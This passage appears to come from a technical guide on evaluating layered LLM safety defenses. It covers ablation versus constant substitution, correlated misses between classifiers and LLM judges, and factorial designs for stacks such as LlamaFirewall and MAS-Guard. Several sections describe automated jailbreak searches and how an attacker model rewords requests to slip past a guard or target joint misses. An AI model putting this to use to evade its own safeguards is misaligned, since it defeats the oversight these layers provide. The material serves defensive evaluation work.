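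The check set also shows that the arbitrator had another problem besides a shortage of harmless inputs. Only 43.65% of the real prompts that reached the arbitrator in that set were attacks. Prompt Guard 2 returned "benign" for 114 of the harmless ones, but the release rule let none of them through. On the check set, Prompt Guard 2 alone detected 78.2% of attacks, compared with 31.2% for the original gateway, and refused slightly fewer harmless prompts. BARBICAN is useful for studying attribution, but these figures give no reason to use it as a defense.

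### A cascade with balanced traffic

BARBICAN could simply be an unusual system. To see when deletion misleads, the researchers simulated a second cascade from the stored scores of public classifiers. Prompt Guard 2 blocks inputs with high scores, allows those with low scores and forwards the rest to Llama Guard 3, another Meta model. A "benign" verdict from Llama Guard 3 releases an input only if its Prompt Guard 2 score is in the lower part of the middle range. Both cascades processed the same 25,000 prompts:

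| | BARBICAN | Public cascade |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs that reach the stage** | 7,453 | 3,541 |
| **Share of attacks among them** | 96.82% | 47.75% |
| **Inputs a "benign" verdict can release** | 152 | 2,009 |
| **Harmless inputs among those** | 0 | 1,231 |
| **Decisions changed by deletion, inputs released** | 674 | 2,253 |
| **Decisions changed by deletion, inputs unresolved** | 135 | 1,288 |
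| **Decisions changed by constant "malicious"** | 12 | 1,288 |
| **Decisions changed by constant "benign"** | 140 | 721 |

In the public cascade, the two methods roughly agree. Deleting Llama Guard 3 and releasing its inputs loses a net 813 correct decisions. Llama Guard 3 makes 972 more correct decisions than a constant "malicious" verdict and 519 more than a constant "benign" verdict. Its quality matters here because the earlier layer sends it a balanced mixture of inputs and the release rule admits more than half of them.

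The researchers then varied which 3,000 inputs reached the arbitrator. When about half were attacks, Llama Guard 3, with its threshold adjusted to those inputs, achieved 70% of the possible gain over the better constant verdict. When at least 97% were attacks, no classifier could have improved on that verdict by more than 80 decisions. At its ordinary threshold, Llama Guard 3 did worse than the better constant verdict once the share of attacks exceeded a cutoff between 74% and 88%, depending on the release rule.

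If 97% of 3,000 inputs are attacks, a classifier that misses 5% of attacks labels about 145 of them "benign". Only 90 inputs are harmless, so it can correctly release at most 90. If the release rule admits everything the classifier labels benign, the classifier does more harm than good, even though its error rate would be respectable on ordinary traffic.

Deleting a stage can overstate or understate its contribution. When the release rule admitted only a tenth of the inputs, deletion with the inputs released gave figures more than nine times as large as substitution did. When the rule admitted all of them, the deletion figures were 0.24 to 0.68 times the substitution figures. Readers therefore can't correct a published deletion figure by assuming it is too high.

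#### How far the results extend

The bound follows from the routing and release rules, so it doesn't depend on a particular set of prompts. It is much less certain how often real stacks come close to it. BARBICAN's developers chose which experiments to run on their system, and 20,519 of the 25,000 prompts came from their own generator. The gateway also contains five hand-written rules for patterns this generator produces, and disabling them lowered the detection rate to 73.18%.

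The public cascade is a simulation, and its balanced case depends on the same prompts. The researchers confirmed the results for mostly-attack traffic on the 6,484 prompts from other sources, but found no balanced groups among them to test. On the independent check set, Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of only 0.560 on the inputs that reached it, and replacing its verdict with a constant "benign" did slightly better. Llama Guard 3's large contribution in the table may therefore not carry over to other traffic.

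Some evidence comes from a defense that the researchers did not build. *SafeHarness* (2026) describes a four-layer defense for agents, and its published code sends an input to a language model only when a text pattern matches. The match alone flags the input as an attack, so the language model's verdict cannot change the flag. But the model also rewrites the text that the agent receives, and holding its verdict fixed would not measure the value of that rewriting. The researchers read the code and tested its routing rule, but they did not run the four operations on the whole defense.

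### An automated check

A stage can lose its influence after an unrelated change elsewhere in the stack, so *Deletion Is Not Substitution* turns constant substitution into a check for continuous integration, the practice of running automatic tests whenever someone changes the code. The idea comes from mutation testing, in which programmers plant bugs to see whether their tests detect them. Here the planted bug is a fixed or random verdict that replaces the stage's own. If the benchmark results are no worse with the bug than with the real stage, the team has a problem to investigate.

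The check works as follows:

1. Run the stack normally and with the verdict fixed at "benign". Work out the results for a constant "malicious" by blocking everything that reaches the stage.
2. Report how many inputs reach the stage, what share are attacks, and how many harmless inputs and attacks a "benign" verdict can release.
3. Raise a flag if the real stage is not significantly better than both constants, using a paired test on the changed decisions.
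4. If a "benign" verdict can release at least 25 harmless inputs, also compare the stage with many sets of random verdicts that contain the same share of "malicious" answers. Raise a flag if the stage is no better than chance.
5. Reject the code change if there is any flag, unless the team has declared that it keeps the stage for another reason.

To test the check, the researchers planted four kinds of fault in the public cascade, at 42 settings they had not used to tune it. They compared it with a regression test, which looks for significantly worse decisions than in a known good version, and with a monitor of the classifier's AUC. The table shows the number of settings at which each method detected the fault:

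| Planted fault | Substitution check | Regression test | AUC monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier's scores reversed** | 31 | 31 | 36 |
| **Classifier's scores mostly random** | 29 | 32 | 36 |
| **Release rule never admits anything** | 42 | 20 | 0 |
| **Classifier's threshold set too low** | 8 | 15 | 0 |

The substitution check is the only method that reliably detects a broken release rule. The AUC monitor cannot detect that fault because the classifier still works. The AUC monitor is better for detecting faults in the classifier itself, and the regression test is better for detecting a shifted threshold.

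The researchers report no false alarms, but they count a flag as false only if the healthy stage beats both constants. At 25 of the 42 settings it did not, and the check raised a flag before anyone planted a fault. Those flags are accurate about the stage's influence, but a team that adopts the check can still expect many of them if attacks make up most of the traffic reaching its routed stages.

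Rerunning the check on past versions of BARBICAN shows what it can add. In early versions, the gateway's memory of known attacks contained entries from the benchmark, and 3,309 harmless inputs that reached the arbitrator were eligible for release. When the tokenizer bug entered the code, the false refusal rate rose from 43.2% to 64.5%. After the developers cleaned the memory, no harmless input remained eligible, and both the bug and its later correction had almost no effect on the results. The check flagged every version after the cleaning. The reruns all used the latest arbitrator model because the older model files were no longer available, so they only approximate what the developers would have seen at the time.

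### What to report with an ablation

*Deletion Is Not Substitution* proposes three additions to any ablation of a routed stage:

- The makeup of the stage's traffic, including the share of attacks, the number of inputs that a "benign" verdict can release, and how many of those are harmless.
- What happened to the stage's inputs when the experimenter switched it off, and which outcomes count as a block.
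- The results with the verdict fixed at "malicious" and at "benign", next to the deletion result. If a stronger component exists, the report should include a transplant as well.

These additions require two runs beyond the deletion run, or three if a transplant is included. None of the 19 defense evaluations surveyed reports what share of a later stage's traffic consists of attacks, and none uses constant substitution.

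A component's measured effect can depend entirely on what counts as a block. CASCADE can allow a request, block it or refer it to a person. In the audit by Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, a local language model reviewed about a third of 5,000 requests, taking an average of 2.5 seconds for each. If a referral counts as a block, the model changed no outcomes, because a guard condition rejected all 93 of its recommendations to release a request. If only outright denials count, the model changed 1,492 outcomes by blocking requests that would otherwise have gone to a person, including 49 harmless ones. A paper could therefore use the same run to describe the model as useless or as saving reviewers a lot of time.

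### The same problem inside neural networks

Interpretability researchers also use ablation on neural networks, and they must choose what to substitute for a missing part. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value can harm a model's predictions. It deletes the information the part carried, and it can "spoof" the rest of the network by supplying misleading information. To minimize spoofing, they replace the part's output with the constant that harms predictions least.

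They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, which had to complete sentences with the right name. For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as setting it to zero, a common form of ablation. Most of the damage from zeroing therefore came from the choice of zero, not from the lost information. Comparing an arbitrator with the better of its two constants follows the same logic. It is much easier because a verdict has only two possible values, while a network component's output has infinitely many and finding the best one requires optimization.

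Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, used a control similar to random verdicts. They replaced the output of single blocks in an image classifier with its average value. They then made a change of the same size at the same place but shuffled its contents, so that it no longer matched what the block had computed. In the smallest version of the model, the real and shuffled changes did almost the same damage, so the ablation mostly measured how sensitive the model was to a change at each position. In another image model, DeiT-Small, the real change reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than the shuffled one, so the method can detect a block whose contents matter. Removing all MambaVision blocks of one type together did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of the single removals.

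## Scoring all layers on the same inputs

Removal and substitution need a new run for each configuration. One run is enough if the layers only inspect an input and return a verdict. The developer runs every layer on every input without letting any of them act, and stores the verdicts in a table with one row per input and one column per layer. A subset of layers would have stopped an attack if at least one of its columns contains "block" in that attack's row. For 13 such layers, the table gives the results for all 8,192 subsets.

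The design also makes comparisons fairer, because every subset faces the same attacks. If a layer produces a score, the developer should store it along with the verdict, to be able to try other thresholds later without rerunning anything. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* documents a service that suits this purpose, since it returns a score between 0 and 1 for each safety check and leaves any action to the application.

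### How misses and false refusals combine

An attack gets through a stack only if every layer misses it (a joint miss). A harmless request fails if any layer blocks it. Adding a layer of this kind can therefore only lower the miss rate and only raise the false refusal rate.

Two layers that make different mistakes stop more attacks together than two that make the same mistakes, but they also refuse more harmless requests. If each layer misses 5% of attacks, the pair misses 5% when both miss the same attacks and none when they miss entirely different ones. If each refuses 5% of harmless requests, the pair refuses 5% when both refuse the same requests and 10% when they refuse entirely different ones. The developer therefore needs one table for attacks and another for harmless requests.

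Developers often multiply miss rates, so that two layers that each miss 10% of attacks should together miss 1%. That assumes independent errors. To see what happens without the assumption, let M₁ equal 1 if the first layer misses a randomly chosen attack and 0 if it catches it, and define M₂ in the same way for the other layer. Their averages are the miss rates p₁ and p₂. The product M₁M₂ equals 1 only when both layers miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. The covariance equals the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations, and a variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). This gives

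joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the success rates in the four-cell example all come from the same 100 attacks. The safety prompt alone lets 20 through, the classifier alone lets 10 through, and 8 get past both. If the two layers failed independently, 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, would get past both. The standard deviations are 0.4 and 0.3, and their product is 0.12, so the other 6 points imply a correlation of 0.06 / 0.12, or 0.5. The highest possible correlation here is 0.67, because the pair cannot miss more than the 10 attacks that the classifier misses.

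A developer can use the formula to describe a pair of layers but not to predict how the pair will perform, because calculating ρ requires knowing their joint misses.

### Why layers fail together

Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s, when they hoped that separately written versions of a program would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why they generally would not. The difficulty of an input, θ, is the share of all programs that people might write for the task that would fail on it. Two programs written independently both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

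joint failure rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose that half of all attacks are easy and neither of two layers misses them, while each layer independently misses 40% of the hard half. Each layer then misses 20% of attacks overall. If their misses were independent across all attacks, the joint miss rate would be 4%. The true rate is half of 0.4², or 8%, because the same attacks are hard for both layers.

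Difficulty also inflates the correlation in the four-cell example. Sixty of the 100 attacks fail even against the bare model, so neither safeguard has to stop them, but they still count as agreement between the two. Among the other 40 attacks, ρ is 0.35 instead of 0.5.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs built by different methods. Each method has its own difficulties, and the covariance between them, which can be negative, replaces the variance. If one layer misses attacks only in one half of the set and the other only in the other half, the pair misses nothing. This is the theoretical case for combining different kinds of safeguard, although Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, warn that developers must measure the dependence between versions rather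 than assume it from how the versions were built.

They also describe the best-known measurement, which used the same design as the table of verdicts. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on the same million test cases. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On average, a majority vote among three versions was still about ten times as reliable as a single version, but some trios were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

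### Rules and judges that check an agent's actions

Yang (2026) applied shared-input scoring in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* to gates that check an AI agent's actions before they run. The rule layer, part of Yang's own AgentTrust software, has 174 text patterns. Four LLM judges, three of Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, read the same actions. Every layer could allow an action, warn about it, block it or refer it to a person for review. Of the 1,119 labelled actions, a gate should block 560, allow 379 and only warn about 180. Yang left the 180 warning cases out of both error rates.

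The table compares two pairs of layers on the 560 actions that a gate should block, with a referral counted as a catch:

| | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule layer and a judge** | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| **Two judges** | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Each judge in the table misses 59 actions. The other judge catches 30 of those, while the rule layer catches 52 despite being less accurate on its own. By the formula above, the correlation is about 0.43 between the two judges and close to zero between the rule layer and the judge.

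Using judges from different companies made little difference. Yang also tested a DeepSeek judge on two of the three collections of actions, and its misses overlapped with those of the other judges about as much as the Claude models' misses overlapped with one another. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives some support for mixing mechanisms instead. It found that probes, which read a model's internal activity, and separate classifiers appear to pick up complementary signals, and that combining them can work better than using either alone.

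#### Multiplication-equivalent layers

To compare stacks, Yang converts a joint miss rate into a number of independent layers. If g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, the number of multiplication-equivalent layers is

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

For the two judges, g is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 0.052, so n is 1.32. The pair is as effective as 1.32 independent layers of the same quality. For the rule layer and the judge, n is 2.06.

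The count n can be misleading because layers that overlap completely give n = 1 only if their miss rates are equal. For example, if a judge misses 10% of attacks and a blocklist misses 86%, n is almost 1.9 even if the blocklist catches nothing that the judge misses. Yang therefore reports the minimum possible value next to each count. With a referral counted as a miss, pairs of judges had counts of 1.22 to 1.44, with minimums of 1.02 to 1.17. The rule layer and a judge had counts of 1.86 to 2.09, with minimums of 1.01 to 1.09.

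These results do not prove that rules and judges fail independently. Yang set a test for independence before collecting the final judge data, and no pair passed, mostly because there were too few joint misses to rule out a moderate association. The rule layer's developers had also tuned it on one of the three collections and patched it after seeing another. On the third, which covers cloud systems and similar infrastructure, it missed 52.9% of the actions it should have blocked. When Yang tried risky code snippets from another research team, every layer missed most of them, and the misses of pairs that included the rule layer were about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

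Yang also could not establish why the judges' misses overlap. Shared difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of their excess joint misses, depending on how Yang scored referrals and which other layers' errors were used to measure difficulty.

#### Solo accuracy and added coverage

A layer's accuracy on its own says little about what it adds to a stack. Yang took each possible stack of three judges and counted how many of its misses another layer would catch. A referral counts as a miss here:

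| Added layer | Solo miss rate | Extra actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule layer** | 13.9% | 17 to 28 |
| **Rule layer with extra cloud rules** | 11.1% | 17 to 28 |
| **Fourth judge** | 13.3% on average | 0 to 13 |
| **Blocklist of 50 patterns** | 85.7% | 2 to 3 |

The extra cloud rules reduced the rule layer's miss rate by 20%, but they added nothing to any of the stacks. On the cloud collection, all four judges had already caught every action the new rules caught. A team that measured only the rule layer would have reported a clear improvement. The result covers one set of rules and fewer than 20 newly caught actions, so other rule updates might well add coverage. The blocklist, by contrast, is nearly useless alone but catches a few actions that three judges miss.

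#### Referrals to a person

GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 actions to a person, compared with 2 to 17 for the other judges. Whether a referral counts as a catch or a miss changed five of Yang's findings:

| Finding | Referral is a catch | Referral is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5's solo miss rate** | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| **Correlation of its misses with other judges'** | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
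| **Actions it adds to the three Claude judges** | 21 | 13 |
| **Equivalent layers in its pairs with Claude judges** | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| **Comparisons in which a rule–judge pair significantly beat two judges** | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Yang describes all five as reversals, though some are only changes in size. In each case, counting referrals as catches made GPT-5.5 look better. How referrals are counted also affects the results for larger stacks. When referrals count as misses, the rule layer with any one judge misses 7 to 14 actions, while all four judges together miss 19. When they count as catches, the four judges miss only 5, which is fewer than three of the four rule–judge pairs miss.

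The right choice depends on whether someone will review the referrals and how often that person decides correctly. Yang had no data on reviewers and recommends reporting both versions. The comparisons in the last row of the table come from the largest collection. On the cloud collection, where the rule layer is weak, rule–judge pairs had no general advantage.

### Attacks tailored to each safeguard

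Nobody adapted Yang's test actions to get past a particular gate. A real attacker may keep rewriting a prompt until it works, and a prompt that defeats one safeguard may be different from a prompt that defeats another. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore separate three quantities that researchers can easily confuse:

- **Shared vulnerability:** whether attackers who tailor a prompt to each safeguard succeed on the same harmful requests.
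- **Shared failure:** whether two safeguards miss the same prompt. This is the joint miss rate in the formula.
- **Assembled-stack success:** how often an attacker who targets the whole stack succeeds.

Shared vulnerability and shared failure do not determine the attack success rate against the full stack. For every request, one tailored prompt could defeat the first safeguard and a different one could defeat the second, while each safeguard would have caught the prompt that defeated the other.

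#### A baseline with no safeguards

To measure shared vulnerability, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran an automated search for working prompts on 100 harmful requests, three times against each of their seven safeguards and three times against the undefended model. The undefended runs had an average pairwise correlation of 0.620 in which requests succeeded. Because no safeguard was present, this correlation came only from the model, the requests, the search and the grading.

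The guard model blocked almost everything, so its results varied too little to correlate usefully with the others. Among the 15 pairs that excluded it, correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Only five pairs exceeded the baseline value of 0.620, by at most 0.026, and the baseline itself varied by 0.094 between pairs of runs. These correlations are therefore not strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

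Most of the agreement came from how hard each harmful behavior was to elicit. The average correlation across the 15 pairs fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171, once the researchers accounted for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect of varying difficulty. The safeguards may still share weaknesses, but this experiment cannot separate those weaknesses from the effect of easy requests.

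#### The same prompts for every safeguard

Alotaibi and Ahmed then ran every safeguard on the 800 final prompts from one round of searches. The results for a filter for improbable text and a probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither had blocked a single prompt, so both passed on the model's own answers. They could tell this apart from redundancy because they had also scored the undefended model on the same prompts, and they recommend that every such study do so.

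Comparing a layer with the undefended model matters even when the layer blocks many prompts. On Llama-2, an older Meta model that refuses more readily, another probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts. Its results still correlated at 0.965 with the undefended model's, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

#### Predictions for the whole stack

Finally, the researchers compared the assembled stack with predictions from its separate parts. They predicted that an attack would succeed if it had succeeded against every safeguard separately, and that the stack would refuse a harmless request if any safeguard had refused it:

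| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack success, six safeguards without the guard model** | 47% | 57% |
| **False refusals, all seven safeguards, 100 requests** | 60% | 83% |
| **False refusals, all seven safeguards, another 400 requests** | 90% | 99.5% |

The predictions were too optimistic on both counts. The researchers attribute this to interactions between the safeguards, but chance in the search explains part of the gap in attack success. Two of the safeguards, both simple text filters, blocked none of the prompts the search tailored to them. Attacking these two together is therefore much like attacking the undefended model, and 72% of attempts succeeded. The prediction was 65% because it counted a request only if two separate searches had both happened to succeed on it.

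The false refusals are better evidence of interaction, because the harmless prompts were fixed and the stack refused the same share of them in all three rounds. Of the 100 harmless requests, the stack refused 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. The voting scheme and a system prompt that encourages refusal both change how the model generates its answer, and together they caused refusals that neither had caused alone. Because the safeguards refused some of the same requests when tested separately, the predicted refusal rate for the stack was 60% rather than the 81% expected if their refusals were independent, but the interaction canceled out that benefit.

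#### A different attacker

The first search wrapped each request in different combinations of ready-made framing sentences. The researchers repeated the experiment with an attacker LLM that read the target's replies and rewrote its prompts. It tried a median of 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 for the first search.

With so few attempts, success against the undefended model fell to 22%. Success against the guard model rose from 3% to 19%. The guard recognized the framing sentences as signs of a jailbreak, but the attacker LLM could reword a request until it appeared harmless. The guard had seemed to reduce attack success by 71 percentage points, but it reduced the new attacker's success by only about 3. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of the new attempts still failed against the guard, but 78% failed with no safeguard at all.

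The finding about shared vulnerability did hold up. The new baseline was 0.296, and only one of the 15 pairs exceeded it, by 0.030. On Llama-2, attacks succeeded so rarely that the baseline ranged from 0.171 to 0.504 across pairs of runs, which was too unstable for a useful comparison.

### Where offline scoring fails

A table of stored verdicts is accurate only if each layer would have returned the same verdict in the real stack. Safety prompts, text cleaners and voting schemes break this condition because they change the text that later layers receive. An agent may also respond to a blocked action by trying another one, which the stored inputs do not include.

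Developers can still use the table for part of the stack. Suppose a stack has five detectors, which only inspect text, and two components that change it. The developer runs the model under all four settings of those two components and scores every detector on the resulting text. These four runs cover all 128 configurations if each input is a single exchange and the order of the layers stays fixed.

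Adaptive attackers are a more serious limitation. In Yang's results, 7 of 560 actions got past both the rule layer and the judge, a joint miss rate of 1.3%. An attacker who can find and reuse one of those seven would succeed close to 100% of the time. An attacker who knows the rules can also write an action that matches none of them. Yang says that a count near two layers offers no assurance against someone who targets the joint misses.

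### Block counts from live traffic

Teams that operate a stack usually have a dashboard of how many requests each layer blocked. A later layer never receives what an earlier one has already stopped, so these counts depend on the order of the layers, like the credits from cumulative addition. Suppose that 1,000 attacks arrive. An input filter would catch 600 of them and a classifier would catch 700, including 500 that both would catch:

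| | Filter's blocks | Classifier's blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Filter runs first** | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| **Classifier runs first** | 100 | 700 | 800 |

With the filter first, the dashboard makes the classifier look like the weaker layer, although it catches more attacks.

Running the layers silently in parallel removes this dependence on order. Each layer records its verdict on every request, and a separate rule decides what the user receives. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect mode", in which a guardrail reports what it would have flagged but takes no action. A team can keep its current safeguards in force and run only the new candidates silently. However, if a current safeguard blocks a message before the model answers, an output classifier has no answer to classify. The team must then either generate the answer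 anyway and withhold it, or leave the classifier's entry in the table blank.

Live traffic is also unlabeled. A block may be a caught attack or a false refusal, and an attack that every layer misses isn't visible in the verdicts, so someone has to review a sample by hand. Silent runs are most informative about false refusals. When Anthropic tested its newer classifiers this way, they flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. Even if every flag were a mistake, the system would have wrongly refused 1 in 2,000 exchanges. For evidence about missed attacks, *Constitutional Classifiers++* relies on more than 1,700 hours of attacks by human testers.

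## Testing every combination of components

Components that change what other components receive need real runs. With two to four of them, a developer can usually run the stack in every configuration, which is called a full factorial design. If each of k components is either off or on, there are 2ᵏ configurations, and statisticians call the three-component version a 2³ design.

### Effects as signed sums

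Experimenters usually code "off" as −1 and "on" as +1. The code for an interaction is the product of the codes of the components involved. The table applies this to the eight configurations that Ahmed and colleagues ran on their chatbot, with S for input screening, C for the labels and rules in the context, and A for output auditing:

| S | C | A | S×C | S×A | C×A | S×C×A | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
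| − | − | − | + | + | + | − | 71.4% |
| + | − | − | − | − | + | + | 44.2% |
| − | + | − | − | + | − | + | 51.8% |
| − | − | + | + | − | − | + | 38.6% |
| + | + | − | + | − | − | − | 31.5% |
| + | − | + | − | + | − | − | 26.7% |
| − | + | + | − | − | + | − | 22.4% |
| + | + | + | + | + | + | + | 11.3% |

A contrast is the sum of the eight results, each multiplied by its sign in one column. For input screening, the four success rates with a plus add up to 113.7 and the four with a minus to 184.2, so the contrast is −70.5. Dividing by 4 gives the main effect, a reduction of 17.6 points. The same calculation gives reductions of 16.0 points for the context rules and 25.0 for output auditing. Any two columns have the same sign in four rows and opposite signs in the other four, so the effect of one component does not bias the estimate for another.

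Dividing the S×A contrast of 24.5 by 2 gives an interaction of 12.3 points. This is the difference between the average amount screening lowers ASR when auditing is off (23.8 points) and when it is on (11.5 points). Many textbooks divide by 4 instead and so report half this value. The other two pairs have interactions of 3.9 and 0.4 points, so most of the overlap is between screening and auditing. The last column measures how much this overlap depends on the context rules. The overlap is 15.3 points without them and 9.2 points with them.

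Most people leave this arithmetic to regression software, which may code the components differently. In the four-cell example, let P stand for the safety prompt and K for the classifier. With −1 and +1, the fitted equation is

ASR = 19.5 − 5.5P − 10.5K + 4.5PK

The coefficients of P and K are half the main effects of 11 and 21 points, and the last coefficient is a quarter of the 18-point interaction. With 0 and 1, the equation for the same four figures is

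ASR = 40 − 20P − 30K + 18PK

The coefficient of P is now the gain from the prompt alone. A paper that reports it as the main effect overstates the prompt's average gain by 9 points, and readers can detect the error only if the paper states how it coded the variables.

*Multi-Factor Experiments*, a set of lecture notes on experimental design, describes a common practice of testing for an interaction and dropping it from the model if the test finds nothing. This makes the later confidence intervals too narrow, because they don't account for the same data having been used to choose the model. The notes recommend deciding in advance whether to include interactions. Including them is safer for a defense stack, because components that stop the same attacks nearly always interact.

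### Precision for a given number of attempts

Ronald Fisher, a statistician at the Rothamsted agricultural research station in England, argued for factorial experiments in 1926, when the usual advice was to vary one thing at a time. A field trial takes a whole season, so it was useful to test several fertilizers on the same plots. Fisher's colleague Frank Yates published a systematic account in 1937, and chemical manufacturers adopted the method after the Second World War.

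The saving comes from using every observation several times. Suppose a developer can afford N attack attempts in all, and each outcome has variance σ². In a factorial design, half of the attempts have a given component on and half have it off, whichever component it is. Its main effect is the difference between two averages of N/2 attempts, so

variance of a main effect = σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N

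In a one-at-a-time plan for k components, the developer splits the N attempts among k + 1 configurations. Each effect is then the difference between two averages of N/(k + 1) attempts:

variance of a one-at-a-time effect = 2(k + 1)σ²/N

With k components, the variance of each component's estimated effect is (k + 1)/2 times as large in a one-at-a-time plan as in the factorial. To match the factorial's precision, the one-at-a-time plan needs twice as many attempts with three components and four times as many with seven. With 800 attempts and three components, the factorial compares 400 attempts with 400 for every component. The one-at-a-time plan compares 200 with 200 and leaves the other 400 out of that comparison.

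This advantage applies only to main effects. A removal loss compares two configurations, each of which gets N/8 attempts in a three-component factorial. Its variance is therefore 16σ²/N, compared with 8σ²/N in a removal plan of the same total size. The factorial is less precise for deciding whether to retire a component, but it also measures the effect of later retiring a second one. The variance of a two-way interaction is also 16σ²/N, so measuring it as precisely as a main effect takes four times as many attempts.

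### Percentage points, ratios and odds

In the four-cell example, ASR was 40% with no safeguards, 20% with the safety prompt, 10% with the classifier and 8% with both. The prompt alone lets through half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and the classifier alone lets through a quarter. If the two worked independently on those attacks, together they would let through an eighth, for an ASR of 5%. (The joint-miss formula gave 2% because it also counted the 60 attacks that fail without any safeguard.)

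Even independent layers, which would give 5%, would show a large interaction in percentage points. The prompt would remove 20 points without the classifier and 5 points with it, a difference of 15. The measured interaction is 18 points, so only the remaining 3 points, the gap between 5% and 8%, are evidence that the two layers tend to miss the same attacks.

On a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios, independence means no interaction. Logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, uses a third scale. It works with the logarithm of the odds, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of failed ones:

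| Scale | Effect of the prompt, classifier off | Effect of the prompt, classifier on | ASR with both on if there were no interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Percentage points** | −20 | −2 | −10%, which is impossible |
| **Ratio of success rates** | × 0.50 | × 0.80 | 5% |
| **Ratio of odds** | × 0.38 | × 0.78 | 4% |

An interaction in percentage points was inevitable here, because the standalone gains of 20 and 30 points add up to more than the starting rate of 40%. The odds scale is close to the ratio scale when success rates are low, but the two differ at a starting rate of 40%. Because logistic regression uses the odds scale, finding an interaction with it does not show that the layers fail together.

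Percentage points are the right unit for measuring how many more attacks a component would stop, but ratios are better for testing whether two layers catch the same attacks. The two measures can lead to different conclusions, so a paper should report the number of successful attacks and attempts in every configuration to let readers calculate either one.

#### Meta's two scanners

Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, describe a set of guardrails that Meta uses in production. They include Prompt Guard 2, the detector that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also tried in BARBICAN, and AlignmentCheck, a language model that checks an agent's reasoning for signs that it has abandoned the user's goal. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents, the two together reduced ASR from 17.6% to 1.75%. *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026), a guide for developers,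 completes the 2×2 design by reporting an ASR of 7.5% with Prompt Guard 2 alone and 2.9% with AlignmentCheck alone.

Prompt Guard 2 lowers the attack success rate (ASR) by 10.1 points on its own but by only 1.2 when AlignmentCheck is already running. It still stops about 40% of the attacks that get past AlignmentCheck, so the smaller drop does not make it redundant. If the two scanners worked independently, ASR with both running would be 1.2%, close to the measured 1.75%, and the interaction would be 8.4 points, compared with the measured 9.0. The pair also reduced the share of tasks the agents completed from 47.7% to 42.7%, so a team would have to weigh the 1.2-point reduction in ASR against whatever part of that loss Prompt Guard 2 causes.

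The choice of scale also affects whether Ahmed and colleagues are right that their layers achieve more together than the sum of their individual effects. With ratios, the claim holds even when each layer's gain is measured on its own, because independent layers would have left an ASR of 17.3%, whereas the full stack left 11.3%. The evidence for this extra benefit is modest because the test set has 284 attacks, many of them paraphrases of others, and the paper's counts for the whole attack collection disagree (2,240 when added up by source, 2,840 by category).

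#### An average over different attacks

Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, ran a 2³ design at Oracle on systems in which several agents work together. A local guard inspects each agent's inputs and tool calls. Semantic checks use a language model to compare messages with a written description of each agent's role, and deterministic checks enforce permitted routes and formats. The deterministic checks never changed overall ASR by more than 0.7 points. The table therefore leaves them off and shows the other two, along with the ASR that independent layers would have produced:

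| ASR with GPT-5.6-Terra | Neither | Local guard | Semantic checks | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All six benchmarks** | 27.1% | 7.8% | 21.7% | 5.1% | 6.2% |
| **ACIArena** (instructions that spread between agents) | 24.0% | 23.8% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| **AgentLeak** (leaks of private data) | 23.1% | 10.2% | 5.7% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| **ASB** (malicious tool use) | 44.6% | 15.0% | 36.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% |
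| **OverThink** (text that wastes reasoning) | 34.5% | 0.0% | 34.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The semantic checks lower the overall attack success rate by 5.4 percentage points without the local guard and by 2.7 with it, so the guard halves their effect by this measure. Measured as the share of remaining attacks they stop, their effect rises from 20% without the guard to 35% with it.

The first row also suggests that the two layers complement each other better than independent layers would, a pattern absent from the other rows and from the two benchmarks left out of the table. The overall figure reflects specialization, with each layer covering attacks the other cannot affect. The local guard stops every OverThink attack, while the semantic checks halve ASR on ACIArena, where the guard does almost nothing. Combining the layers helps against this mixture of attacks, but OverThink contributes about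 a third of the attack cases, and the interaction would differ for another mixture. Reports should therefore give a stack's factorial results separately for each type of attack.

### Success rates of zero

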